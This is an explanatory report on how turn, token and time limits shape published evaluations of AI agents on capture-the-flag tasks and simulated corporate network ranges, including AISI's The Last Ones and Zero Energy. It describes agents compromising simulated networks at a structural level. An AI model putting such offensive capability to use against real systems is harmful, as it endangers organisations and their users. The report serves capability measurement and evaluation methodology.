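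These conversions depend on the model, tools and tasks, so one worked out for one setup can't be reused for another. Evaluators often can't make them because published reports omit the limits. McFadyen and colleagues looked at 61 sources for the five benchmarks in their main experiment. The turn cap and the cost cap were each undocumented in 93% of them, the time limit in 77%, the token budget in 69% and the number of submissions in 46%. A source that lists no turn cap may describe an evaluation that had none, but readers can't tell.

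### What happens when the budget runs out

In Inspect, reaching a limit ends the run without an error, and the scorer grades whatever answer exists at that point. AISI notes that the result is nearly always "incorrect". A turn cap takes effect between actions, while a time cap can interrupt a command or a model's response partway through.

How much an agent loses when its budget runs out depends on whether it has saved anything that can earn credit. In Sonthalia and colleagues' benchmark, the agent writes its answers to a file. When the budget runs out, the evaluator scores the file and fills any gaps with uninformative answers, so an agent that saves early keeps credit for that work. A CTF flag earns no partial credit, so the agent has to submit it before the limit unless the evaluator also looks for the flag in observations.

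A scaffold can keep a final turn for submission, but under a token cap it must reserve many tokens to do so. Reserving the last 5% of a 2.5-million-token budget sets aside 125,000 tokens, which by turn 56 of the example is enough for one turn but not two.

In a scaffold with several agents, the effect of a limit also depends on whether it stops one agent or the whole attempt. According to UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026), a release of Inspect dated 31 October 2026 fixed cases in which a limit reached by one agent ended the whole attempt instead of only that agent's work. Before the fix, a sub-agent that ran out of budget could prevent its supervisor from continuing.

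A run can reach the limit without needing more time. Ye and colleagues had a model classify 1,759 runs and found that 504, or 28.7%, had reached the message limit. The model classified looping as at least part of the cause in more than half of these. A higher limit would probably have helped those runs very little.

Conversely, a generous cap may rarely end a run. When McFadyen and colleagues' agents received no feedback on their answers, the token budget ended 34.5% of runs on Terminal-Bench but less than 8% on each of the other four benchmarks. The rule against repeated answers ended the rest. It is therefore useful to report both the limits and how many runs reached each one.

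### Does it help to tell an agent its budget?

An agent can plan around a limit only if the limit appears in its context. Inspect's scaffold code can look up the remaining budget, and the evaluator can add this to an observation. Sonthalia and colleagues give the agent tools that report its remaining time and tokens. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) describes two ways to put the information in the prompt. One states the number of tool calls left. The other gives the price per call, the total budget and the calls made so far, and the model must calculate how many calls are left.

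*Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang et al., 2025) tested the effect directly with agents that answer questions by searching the web. After each tool response, its Budget Tracker adds a short message stating how many calls the agent has used and how many remain. With up to 100 calls for each of two tools, the tracker raised accuracy by 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points in all nine combinations of three models and three benchmarks.

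They also compared different limits, using Gemini 2.5 Pro on one benchmark:

| Version | Limit per tool | Mean searches used | Accuracy | Mean cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tracker | 10 | 7.87 | 10.3% | 5.2 cents |
| No tracker | 30 | 13.77 | 10.5% | 8.0 cents |
| No tracker | 100 | 14.24 | 12.6% | 9.9 cents |
| Tracker | 10 | 8.48 | 12.8% | 6.8 cents |

With the tracker and a limit of 10 searches, the agent did about as well as it did with no tracker and a limit of 100, for 31% less money. Without the tracker, the agent used an average of only 14 of its 100 searches, so it usually stopped before reaching the limit. Liu and colleagues found that it often stopped because it believed it had a good enough answer or was stuck.

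The evidence for the tracker is consistent, but the gains are small. Without the tracker, accuracy rose by 2.1 points when the limit rose from 30 to 100, although the agent averaged only half a search more. Either a few long runs account for that rise or much of it is chance. The tracker's gains are of similar size, so they could also be partly chance. The tracker also came with advice on how to use tools at different budget levels and a reminder to use resources well, so some of the benefit may come from the advice instead of the count.

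Giving an agent a clock seems less reliable. Ma and colleagues gave models a timer tool and three quarters of their usual time to answer maths and science questions. On one set of competition problems, DeepSeek-V3.2 used a tool in every run and GPT-5.1 in 40% of runs, but each finished only a third of its runs on time. An agent may fail to check the timer, or check it and still misjudge how much work remains.

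*BAGEN* (Lin, Wang et al., 2026) tested that judgement by asking agents at each step to predict upper and lower bounds on the budget they still needed. Across five agents and four environments, task ability correlated only weakly with budget awareness (about 0.35). Stopping runs early based on the predictions saved 28–64% of the tokens spent on failed runs.

No published test seems to have given security agents a running count of their budget and compared their scores with and without it. The web-search results may not carry over to penetration tests, where one command can take a second and the next an hour. In a CTF, the most obvious use of a warning is to stop an agent that already has a likely flag from spending its last turn on another command. Evaluators could find out how often this happens by counting the runs in existing logs that reached the limit with the correct flag in an observation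 but never submitted it.

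## How much did limits of 10 to 100 turns hold agents back?

Between 2023 and mid-2025, several of the best-known evaluations of security agents set limits of 10 to 100 turns per run. Evaluators have since dropped those limits, and by 2026 AISI was plotting runs of up to 100 million tokens. The earlier scores fairly reflect what models of the time could do only if the limits did not hold them back much.

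The highest limits were in joint tests by UK AISI and its American counterpart, the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI). The institutes tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October 2024 (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) and published a similar test of OpenAI's o1 that December (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

| Evaluation | Year | Turn limit per run |
|---|---|---|
| InterCode-CTF's default agent | 2023 | 10 |
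| Cybench | 2024 | 15, or 5 per subtask |
| AutoPenBench | 2024 | 30 or 60, depending on the task |
| Joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2024 | 100 |
| Joint test of o1 | 2024 | up to 100 |
| Plain agents on InterCode-CTF | 2024 | 10, then 12, later 30 |
| Wei and colleagues' sweep | 2025 | 10, 20 and 30 |

Wei and colleagues list seven earlier studies and report that only two of them, the original InterCode paper and the o1 test, varied the turn limit. Nobody published how a few more turns would have changed the results of the other five.

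### Flags found too late to submit

Turtayev and colleagues first tested InterCode-CTF's own agent with its limit of ten turns. In one run on each of their 85 tasks, o1-preview solved 49, GPT-4 solved 40 and GPT-4o solved 26. The researchers saw in the logs that agents often found a flag but had no turn left to submit it, so they raised the limit to 12. Submitting a flag takes only one turn, so even this small increase should let many such runs succeed.

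The effect of the two extra turns was not measured separately, because at the same stage the agent also got a longer history, longer observations, and a Kali Linux environment with extra software. Structured output also forced GPT-4o's responses into a fixed format, which made its commands and flags more reliable.

The researchers then tried different ways of prompting the agent. With ReAct, it wrote a thought before every action. Their best version, ReAct&Plan, had 30 turns and used o1-preview for one planning step before turn 12. It solved 81 of the 85 tasks with up to five runs each, including all 29 general-skills tasks and 25 of the 26 reverse-engineering tasks.

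Most of this improvement came without a higher turn limit. With GPT-4o and a limit of ten turns, the first ReAct agent solved 83% of the tasks, while the original agent had solved 43 of 85 (about half), even with ten runs per task.

The tests that changed one setting of the best agent at a time included the turn limit:

| Change to the best agent | Tasks solved (of 85) | Tasks lost |
|---|---|---|
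| None | 81 | – |
| GPT-4o mini writes thoughts and actions | 71 | 10 |
| InterCode's command format, no structured output | 73 | 8 |
| 10 turns instead of 30 | 77 | 4 |
| No planning step | 78 | 3 |
| No additional packages | 78 | 3 |
| 10-second timeout | 78 | 3 |
| GPT-4o writes the plan | 79 | 2 |

Cutting the limit from 30 turns to 10 reduced the number of tasks solved by four, about a tenth of the 38-task gap between GPT-4o's 43 and the final 81. The output format made twice as much difference. The four-task difference is uncertain because results varied between runs. If the two versions disagreed on only those four tasks, chance alone would make all four favor the same version one time in eight.

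The turn limit may account for even less than that. The planning step came just before turn 12, so unless the researchers moved it for this test, an agent with ten turns never reached it. In that case, the fair comparison is with the agent that had 30 turns and no plan, which solved 78 tasks, only one more than the agent with ten turns.

Ten turns may not always have been enough. Five runs of ten turns give an agent 50 turns in total, and the lower limit might have hurt more if the agent had only one run. The tasks were also easy for the improved agent, which often solved them in one or two turns. The original agent wasted turns on badly formatted commands, so the ten-turn limit probably held it back more than it did the improved agent.

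More computation within each turn didn't help with the last four tasks either. The researchers tried Tree of Thoughts, in which the agent proposes five actions per turn, tests each one in a reset environment and continues from the two most promising. It did no better than ReAct&Plan.

### Cybench's 15 turns and the institutes' 100

On Cybench, Zhang and colleagues allowed five turns per subtask, and this limit stopped agents before they could answer. An agent leaves a subtask unanswered only if it runs out of turns, refuses or hits a technical fault. Claude 3.5 Sonnet submitted an answer to 63% of subtasks, GPT-4o to 49% and Gemini 1.5 Pro to 22%.

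GPT-4o scored 29% on subtasks, but it was right 58% of the time when it submitted an answer. Answering every subtask at that accuracy would have doubled its score. This overstates what more turns could have achieved, since the unanswered questions were probably harder.

The effect of the 15-turn limit is less clear. Without subtasks to guide them, the eight models together solved eight of the 11 tasks that had taken the first human team up to 11 minutes, and none of the 29 that had taken longer. The turn limit could have caused this sharp cut-off, because harder tasks usually take more steps, but so could the models' failure to come up with the ideas those tasks require.

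Zhang and colleagues refer readers to the institutes' test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a better picture of what agents could do. With 100 turns, the institutes' best model averaged 26.5% on Cybench and solved a task that took the first human team to solve it 75 minutes. The best score in Zhang and colleagues' main test was 17.5%, also with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The nine-point gap does not measure the effect of 85 extra turns. Zhang and colleagues warn that the results are not directly comparable because the scaffolds and other conditions differed. They also used the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while US AISI and UK AISI tested the October upgrade.

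Other results from Cybench show how much a scaffold can change a score when the turn limit stays the same. Zhang and colleagues gave agents a continuous terminal in place of separate commands, with three runs per task:

| Model and mode | Separate commands | Continuous terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, no subtasks | 17.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with subtasks | 17.5% | 27.5% |
| GPT-4o, no subtasks | 17.5% | 10.0% |
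| GPT-4o, with subtasks | 22.5% | 20.0% |

With the terminal and subtasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose by ten points. The hardest task it solved had taken humans just over two hours, compared with 52 minutes for the hardest it had solved before. This improvement is as large as the gap between the two studies, and it required no extra turns. GPT-4o's results got worse, so it is hard to predict whether a new scaffold will help or hurt.

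Memory is another possible cause. In a separate test with one run per task, Zhang and colleagues let the agent keep its full history instead of only the last three turns. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then solved six tasks, down from seven, and GPT-4o solved five either way.

This suggests that a short memory did little harm in 15-turn runs, but it may do much more harm in 100-turn runs. By its last call, an agent that remembers three turns has lost 11 earlier turns in a 15-turn run and 96 in a 100-turn run. Increasing both turns and memory might therefore help even if increasing either alone does little, but Zhang and colleagues did not test this.

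The institutes could answer part of this question from their logs. If the agent doesn't know its limit, a 100-turn run also shows what would have happened with any lower limit. For example, counting the runs that produced the flag by turn 15 would give the score for a 15-turn limit with the same model and scaffold.

Zhang and colleagues conclude from both sets of results that the best agents lacked reasoning ability and security insight, not the ability to carry out a plan. This is persuasive for the hardest tasks. Even with 100 turns, the institutes' agent did not solve the tasks that had taken experts several hours. In Zhang and colleagues' own tests, no model solved the hardest task, Robust CBC, even when the subtasks pointed to the right technique. The evidence is weaker for tasks of medium difficulty, where the institutes' agent got further, which may have been partly due to the extra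 turns.

### The same agent with 10, 20 and 30 turns

Wei and colleagues tested this more directly by changing the turn limit while keeping the model, scaffold and tasks the same. They used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model for programming, with the scaffold from NYU CTF, a benchmark of 200 university-level tasks. Because they removed the scaffold's tool for giving up, a stuck agent had to carry on. They tested the agent on NYU CTF, Cybench and 36 InterCode-CTF tasks.

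The table shows how many tasks the agent solved on average in one run at each, calculated from the paper's failure counts.

| Benchmark | Tasks | 10 turns | 20 turns | 30 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterCode-CTF | 36 | 17.3 (48.1%) | 19.8 (55.0%) | 20.9 (58.1%) |
| Cybench | 40 | 2.0 (5.0%) | 2.6 (6.5%) | 2.5 (6.3%) |
| NYU CTF | 200 | 5.1 (2.6%) | 6.5 (3.3%) | 6.8 (3.4%) |

Tripling the turn limit added ten percentage points on the school-level tasks and about one on each of the harder benchmarks. Wei and colleagues call the improvement significant but note that gains slow as the limit rises.

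On InterCode-CTF, the agent solved 48% of the tasks within ten turns. It solved 13% of the remaining tasks with ten more turns, and 7% of those still unsolved with another ten. If every task had the same chance of being solved in each block of ten turns, these percentages would be about the same. They fall because the remaining tasks are harder, the agent is stuck, or both.

The gain from 20 to 30 turns could be noise. Wei and colleagues elsewhere report a 58% success rate for 20 turns on the same 36 tasks, which matches the table's figure for 30. They also tried limits from 20 to 80 turns and found no improvement beyond 40, so the best limit for this agent on these tasks was probably between 20 and 40.

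The results on the harder benchmarks are less informative because the model was too weak to show much benefit from extra turns. It solved only about three tasks in a hundred. A stronger model of the same period might have gained more, but the sweep tested only one model.

### What agents did with the extra turns

Wei and colleagues also sorted the failed runs by how they ended. The table gives the average number of failed tasks in each category.

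| How the run failed | InterCode-CTF, 10 turns | InterCode-CTF, 30 turns | Cybench, 10 turns | Cybench, 30 turns | NYU CTF, 10 turns | NYU CTF, 30 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn limit, no other fault identified | 11.8 | 4.5 | 25.5 | 12.6 | 131.2 | 72.5 |
| Badly formatted responses | 0.6 | 3.7 | 5.8 | 14.7 | 14.3 | 60.5 |
| Full context window | 3.7 | 4.9 | 2.0 | 5.9 | 13.4 | 31.5 |
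| Same response repeated | 1.2 | 1.0 | 3.6 | 3.4 | 33.8 | 21.5 |
| Wrong flags | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| Other | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 4.3 |
| All failures | 18.7 | 15.1 | 38.0 | 37.5 | 194.9 | 193.2 |

On NYU CTF, raising the limit from 10 to 30 turns removed almost 59 failures from the first row, but the agent solved fewer than two additional tasks. Most of the other tasks failed in a different way. The gain was larger relative to the drop in first-row failures on InterCode-CTF, where the agent solved 3.6 more tasks and had 7.3 fewer of those failures.

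Badly formatted responses increased the most on all three benchmarks. Wei and colleagues suggest that long contexts overwhelm the agent until it stops following the required format. They also capped each response at 1,024 tokens, which may have cut some responses off before the command was complete.

Formatting errors can also use up turns in short runs. In one of Zhang and colleagues' terminal runs, GPT-4o left out the newline that makes a command run, and received only a notice that there had been no output for 30 seconds. It attributed the failure to the terminal, took eight more turns to add the newline, and then went back to leaving it out. Eight turns are more than half of Cybench's limit, so a higher limit would have improved this run's chances, but fixing the interface would have helped more.

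The model's context window held 128,000 tokens, and the scaffold did not reliably remove old text. An average of about 4,300 tokens per turn would fill the window in 30 turns. The run then ends, so a higher turn limit makes no difference.

In one run with a limit of 60 turns, the agent repeated the same response from turn 5 until the end, announcing each time that it would inspect a list of memory addresses. Only the first four turns were useful, so a limit of 10 would have given the same result with 50 fewer turns.

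The table probably understates how often agents got stuck. Wei and colleagues counted a run as repetitive only if its last five turns were all the same response, so an agent that alternated between two useless commands would fall into another category. Repetition may also reinforce itself, because a language model is likely to repeat a response that already appears several times in its context. A new run starts without those copies, which is one reason it can succeed where a longer first run would not.

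Some runs ended long before the turn limit because the agent submitted a wrong answer. One Cybench task hides its flag in two pieces. In all three runs by agents that wrote only commands, without notes or reasoning, the agent found one piece and submitted it as the whole flag, which ended the run. An agent that also wrote reflections recognised the piece as a fragment and kept looking for the rest.

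## How far do recent models gain from larger budgets?

Wei and colleagues' agent gained nothing from limits above 40 turns. Its model was weak, but many stronger models also used to level off early. They lost track of what they had done, recovered badly from failures and planned poorly over long runs, so a larger budget mostly added cost. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) reports that this began to change with models released in November 2025.

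### Runs of 50 million tokens and 1,000 turns

AISI carried out the study with Irregular, an AI security company. Each tested some models released before November 2025 and some released that month on a subset of its own private security tasks. AISI let each run use up to 50 million tokens, 20 times the cap in its transcript study. Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. AISI used compaction, and Irregular used a similar method.

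Both groups of models solved more tasks with larger budgets. The newer models were still improving at the top of the range, where the older ones gained less. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. An evaluation capped at 10 million would have counted those tasks as beyond the models' abilities.

AISI found that success rose roughly with the logarithm of the tokens used, so each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. In its illustrative example, which is not a measured result, a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, each adding about 5.4 points. The first doubling would take 2 million extra tokens, while doubling again from 50 million would take another 50 million.

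Single runs were still fairly cheap. AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and never as much as $60. Irregular's averaged under $1 on easier tasks and up to $20 on medium and most hard ones, though a few hard tasks came close to $100 per run. Evaluations become expensive when runs are repeated. At $10 a run, five runs at each of 71 tasks cost about $3,550 for one model.

AISI and Irregular state three limits to their findings. They tested only security tasks. They could not separate the scaffold's contribution to the gain from the model's, although older and newer models behaved differently with the same type of scaffold. They had enough runs to show that success rises with budget, but too few to estimate success rates precisely.

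The agreement between the two organisations is the most persuasive part of the study, because they used different tasks and counted the budget in different units. But the tasks are private, so nobody else can repeat the test.

### How to read a success curve

McFadyen and colleagues, writing in June 2026, plot results like these as a success curve. It shows the average score that runs have reached by each token count. For run *i*, let *s* be its final score and *κ* the number of tokens it had used when it first reached that score:

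```
S_i(t) = 0      while t < κ_i
S_i(t) = s_i    once t ≥ κ_i
y(t)   = average of S_i(t) over all runs
```

On a CTF task, *s* is 1 if the run finds the flag and 0 otherwise. Suppose an agent makes five runs at one task, each capped at 50 million tokens. Three runs find the flag, after 3, 12 and 30 million tokens, and two never do. The curve stays at zero until 3 million tokens, where it rises to 20%, then rises to 40% at 12 million and 60% at 30 million. As with the institutes' 100-turn runs, one set of long runs gives the score for every lower cap.

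A curve of this kind can't fall, because each run keeps its best score, so it doesn't show when an agent finds the right answer and later replaces it with a wrong one. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or last submission of each run that had received no feedback, success rates dropped on most benchmarks. This limitation matters less for CTFs, where the agent learns at once that a flag is correct.

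To describe how fast a curve is still rising when the budget runs out, the researchers compare its height at the cap with its height at half the cap:

```
slope at the cap = [y(cap) − y(cap/2)] / log10 2
```

Dividing the gain from one doubling of the token budget by log10 2 (about 0.301) gives the gain per tenfold increase. If agents solve 60% of tasks within 25 million tokens and 63% within 50 million, the slope is 3/0.301, or about 10 points per tenfold increase. At that rate, agents would solve about 73% of tasks within 500 million tokens. But this slope is based only on the last doubling, and the next one may add less.

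McFadyen and colleagues treat a curve as having levelled off if its slope is below 1 point per tenfold increase in budget, or about 0.3 points per doubling. This is a very strict test for a plateau. With five runs at each of 71 tasks, one success among the 355 runs is worth 0.28 points, so two successes in the second half of the budget are enough for the curve to count as still rising.

### The CTF tasks and The Last Ones

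All ten models that AISI had run on its suite of 71 CTF tasks, from OpenAI's o3 (April 2025) to Anthropic's Mythos Preview (April 2026), had scores that were still rising at the cap of 50 million tokens. Two late successes would be enough to count as a rise, so this shows only that no model had completely stopped improving. Because even o3 had not quite levelled off, November 2025 also looks less like a sharp break. The newer models differ from the older ones in how much they gain.

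McFadyen and colleagues split progress into three parts to find out what newer models do better. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two of its five runs. Reliability is how often it succeeds on those tasks, and efficiency is how few output tokens it needs for them. On the CTF tasks, newer models improved on all three, and their gains in reach and reliability were larger on harder tasks.

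Across all the benchmarks, reach and reliability improved more consistently than efficiency. The CTF benchmark was one of the two with the largest efficiency gains. A newer model therefore needs less budget than its predecessor for many of the tasks both can solve, but more budget for the hard tasks that only it can solve. An evaluation with a low budget cap will capture the efficiency gains but miss much of the improvement in reach.

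McFadyen and colleagues reused AISI's earlier security test data instead of running new tests. Some of that data is also behind the March study, so the two publications do not independently confirm each other. Irregular's tasks remain the main independent evidence. The scaffold also signalled to the agents when they had succeeded, which a real target may not do so clearly.

The data for The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step corporate network, cover five models with up to 100 million tokens per run. Three were still making progress at the cap. The oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the newest, Mythos Preview, had levelled off, probably for opposite reasons. Sonnet 4.5 seems to have reached the limit of its ability early in the chain of steps, while Mythos Preview levelled off at a high average.

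With five runs of 32 steps, one extra step in a single run would have given a slope of about 2 points, so no run of either model got further between 50 and 100 million tokens. This is a plateau, though five runs are a small sample.

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range. In April, AISI reported that it finished all 32 steps in three of ten runs and averaged 22 steps across all ten, compared with an average of 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. These figures imply that the other seven runs averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6, so most of the difference between the two models' averages comes from the three complete runs.

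GPT-5.5 later finished the range in two of ten attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Two successes in ten and three in ten are too close to rank the models. A newer version of Mythos Preview, the one in McFadyen and colleagues' data, was the first model to solve both ranges that AISI was using at the time.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* reported in July that no model completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. Under the 2.5-million-token cap from AISI's transcript study, no model would have completed it. The average number of steps completed would still have separated strong models from weak ones, which is a good reason to report partial progress when the budget is small.

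### Where a larger budget adds little

McFadyen and colleagues ran six models, from Opus 4 and GPT-5 to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on five benchmarks outside security: Terminal-Bench, SWE-Bench Pro, FrontierMath (research-level mathematics), Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields) and HealthBench (medical conversations, graded against doctors' criteria). For each benchmark, they compared the average score at the largest budget that published evaluations usually allow with the score at the study's higher cap.

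The last column of this table divides each gain by the number of tenfold increases between the two budgets.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Higher cap (tokens) | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
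| Terminal-Bench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |

HealthBench is the clearest case where a larger budget barely helped. All six models levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens, and a budget more than 600 times as large added almost nothing. The agent has no tools on this benchmark, so it can't test its answer against anything. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an exploit.

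This explanation doesn't fit SWE-Bench Pro as well, because agents there can run code. When the scaffold told agents whether each answer was right, 68.7% of runs ended with a correct answer and 31.0% ended because the agent kept submitting the same wrong one. Only 0.3% used up the 30 million tokens, so a higher cap could have helped at most that 0.3%. In the runs that ended on repeated wrong answers, either the agents had run out of new ideas or the rule against repeated answers had stopped them too early.

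Terminal-Bench looks flat in the fourth column but not in the fifth, because its 1.3-point gain came from a budget only 1.4 times as large. Relative to the budget increase, that gain is almost as steep as FrontierMath's. The estimate is rough because the gain varied a lot between models, but it agrees with the slopes at the cap, where all six models' scores were still rising. More Terminal-Bench runs also ran out of tokens, 13.2% even when agents received feedback.

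The FrontierMath figure is also uncertain, because it comes from only 12 problems and the spread between models is nearly as large as the average gain.

Some evidence suggests that much longer software tasks benefit from much larger budgets. On MirrorCode, a test from the research organisation Epoch AI in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch, a recent model used up to a billion tokens and made progress that earlier models could not. AISI estimates that this work would take a human engineer weeks. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro may be flat beyond 16 million tokens because its tasks are short enough for that budget, not because larger budgets stop helping with software work in general.

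### Why 25% and 1 point can both be right

AISI's July post seems to contradict the table. It reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro by about 25%. McFadyen and colleagues, also at AISI, found gains of only 1.3 and 0.3 points on the same two benchmarks.

The July figure starts at 1 million tokens, near the bottom of the range that published evaluations of both benchmarks use, while the paper's gains start at the top. Both results are correct if the curves rise steeply up to several million tokens and then flatten.

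The units probably differ as well. The July post doesn't specify whether 25% means percentage points or a relative increase, but a companion figure suggests it is relative. The post reports a gain of about 22% for mathematics and academic questions, with the budget for Humanity's Last Exam ending at 5 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues found a gain of only 11.9 points on that benchmark from 64,000 to 5 million tokens. Since a success curve never falls, the gain from 1 to 5 million can't be larger than that. On FrontierMath, the gain from 1 to 10 million was 11.7 points. No average of the two can reach 22 points, so the 22% must be relative if it comes from the same runs, and the 25% is presumably relative too.

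Average success on the two software benchmarks was about 66% at the highest budgets, so a relative gain of 25% would mean a rise of about 13 percentage points, from about 53%. That gain is large for an evaluator who normally stops at 1 million tokens, but it is irrelevant to one who already allows 16 million.

### What a budget does to a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that it completes at a stated success rate. AISI uses a rate of 80% for its CTF tasks. It fits an S-shaped curve to each model's successes and failures against human time, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 80%. To get the horizon for a smaller budget, it counts any success that took more tokens than that budget allows as a failure and fits the curve again. For example, a run that finds the flag after 8 million tokens is a success under a 50-million-token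 budget and a failure under a 2.5-million-token budget.

Most of the successes lost under a smaller budget are on long tasks. AISI found the fewest tokens any agent used to solve each of 78 CTF tasks, and did the same for 211 software tasks from METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities. The number of tokens grew with the time a person needs for the task, raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0. A task that takes a person twice as long therefore needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens.

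The Last Ones fits this relationship reasonably well. If a one-hour task needs 2 million tokens, a 20-hour task would need between 16 and 40 million, and models needed at least 30 million to finish the range. AISI's rule of thumb fits less well and is too loose to plan a budget with. It gives thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. But a 40-hour week is only 40 times as long as an hour, so even if token use grew in proportion to task length (a power of 1.0), millions would become only tens or hundreds of millions.

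The effect on the estimated horizons is large:

| | Budget of 2.5 million tokens | Budget of 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One recent model | about 40 minutes | about 4 hours |
| The frontier in July 2026 | about 2 hours | about 14 hours |

The same model can thus have a horizon of two hours or of most of a waking day, depending on the budget the evaluator chose. Horizons from different evaluations are comparable only if the budgets match.

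Increasing the token budget 20-fold made the horizons six or seven times as long. If tokens were the only obstacle, the horizons should have grown at least 20-fold, because the number of tokens a task needs grows no faster than its length. Agents must therefore also fail long tasks for other reasons, often enough to keep their success rate below 80%. The comparison is approximate because the token figures describe the successes that used the fewest tokens, while the horizons describe reliable success.

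Models also appear to improve faster over time when tested with larger budgets. For models released in the year to July 2026, AISI's fitted trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. AISI had previously estimated that horizons at 2.5 million tokens were doubling every 4.7 months. If the past year's models had kept that pace at the lower budget, a 60% steeper trend would mean doubling about every 2.9 months. This is only an illustration, because the earlier estimate begins in late 2024 and covers a longer period. Both trends also rest on the few leading models at each point, so one unusual release could shift them noticeably.

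AISI notes that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set. A steeper average trend therefore doesn't mean that an upgrade helps on every task.

### Zero Energy

AISI built harder ranges after Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) introduced the hardest of these, Zero Energy, on 1 December. It simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Zero Energy has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and lacks the route to the goal that designers built into the earlier range by planting weaknesses.

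Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*, which summarises AISI's technical report, describes a network with separate corporate, management and research sections, single sign-on, a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic and automated protection on its computers. The agent starts on a Kali Linux machine with network access but no login details. To succeed, it must gain administrative control of the research section, which it proves by recovering a particular stored credential. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design and found no complete route to the goal, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

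AISI tested three OpenAI models:

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run with GPT-6 Astra. Twelve successes in 12 runs are strong evidence of reliability, although a model with a true success rate of 78% would achieve this about one time in 20.

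GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Headlines reported this time, but the median run took almost three times as long. AISI had expected that no model released in 2026 would solve the range.

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, so at least six of its 12 runs used that many or more. If that count includes resent history, as AISI's caps do, the 50-million-token limit from the CTF tests would have stopped those six runs before they finished and cut the model's score from 100% to at most 50%. A limit of 24 hours per run would have changed the comparison between the models. At least six of GPT-6 Astra's 11 completed runs took 42.6 hours or longer, so it could have succeeded in at most five, while GPT-6.2 Astra's median run would have finished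 hours before the limit.

Help Net Security reports the resources that successful runs used, but not the cap on each run or the scaffold. The cap matters most for interpreting GPT-5.6 Sol's zero. If its runs stopped making progress long before the limit, the model probably could not solve the range, but if they were still advancing when the budget ran out, the zero is only a lower bound. The scaffold matters too, because a run of 73 million tokens depends on compaction or something like it. Each model was also tested at only one budget, so the results show that success required very long runs but not how the success rate rose with budget, which AISI could work out from its logs.

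AISI also found an error in the range's router configuration. It let the models reach internal servers directly from their starting machine, without first breaking into the computers on the edge of the network, though they still had no login details. Mathur reports that AISI describes this as starting from a position of "assumed compromise", and that it plans to fix the error and test starting points both outside and inside the network. The successes are therefore evidence of what the models can do once inside the network, but much weaker evidence that they could have broken in.

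The mistake probably doesn't explain the gap between the models. GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same head start and still failed every time.

Other conditions also made the range easier to attack than a well-run company network. No human or AI defender watched for the intrusion or responded to it. AISI had to switch off one Windows feature that protects stored credentials because it did not work well on the simulated machines. The software lacked patches released from September 2026 onwards. The network was small, with no real users or cloud services. The models also ran without the safeguards OpenAI applies to its public versions.

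AISI nevertheless calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling", as The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* reports. This is reasonable for the range as AISI ran it, because a better scaffold, a larger budget or human help could each have made the runs faster or let a weaker model succeed. But the results are not a lower bound for attacks on real companies, where an intruder would face defenders and would not have had the router error. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, makes a similar point in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, saying the results don't prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or that a model could evade a capable security team.

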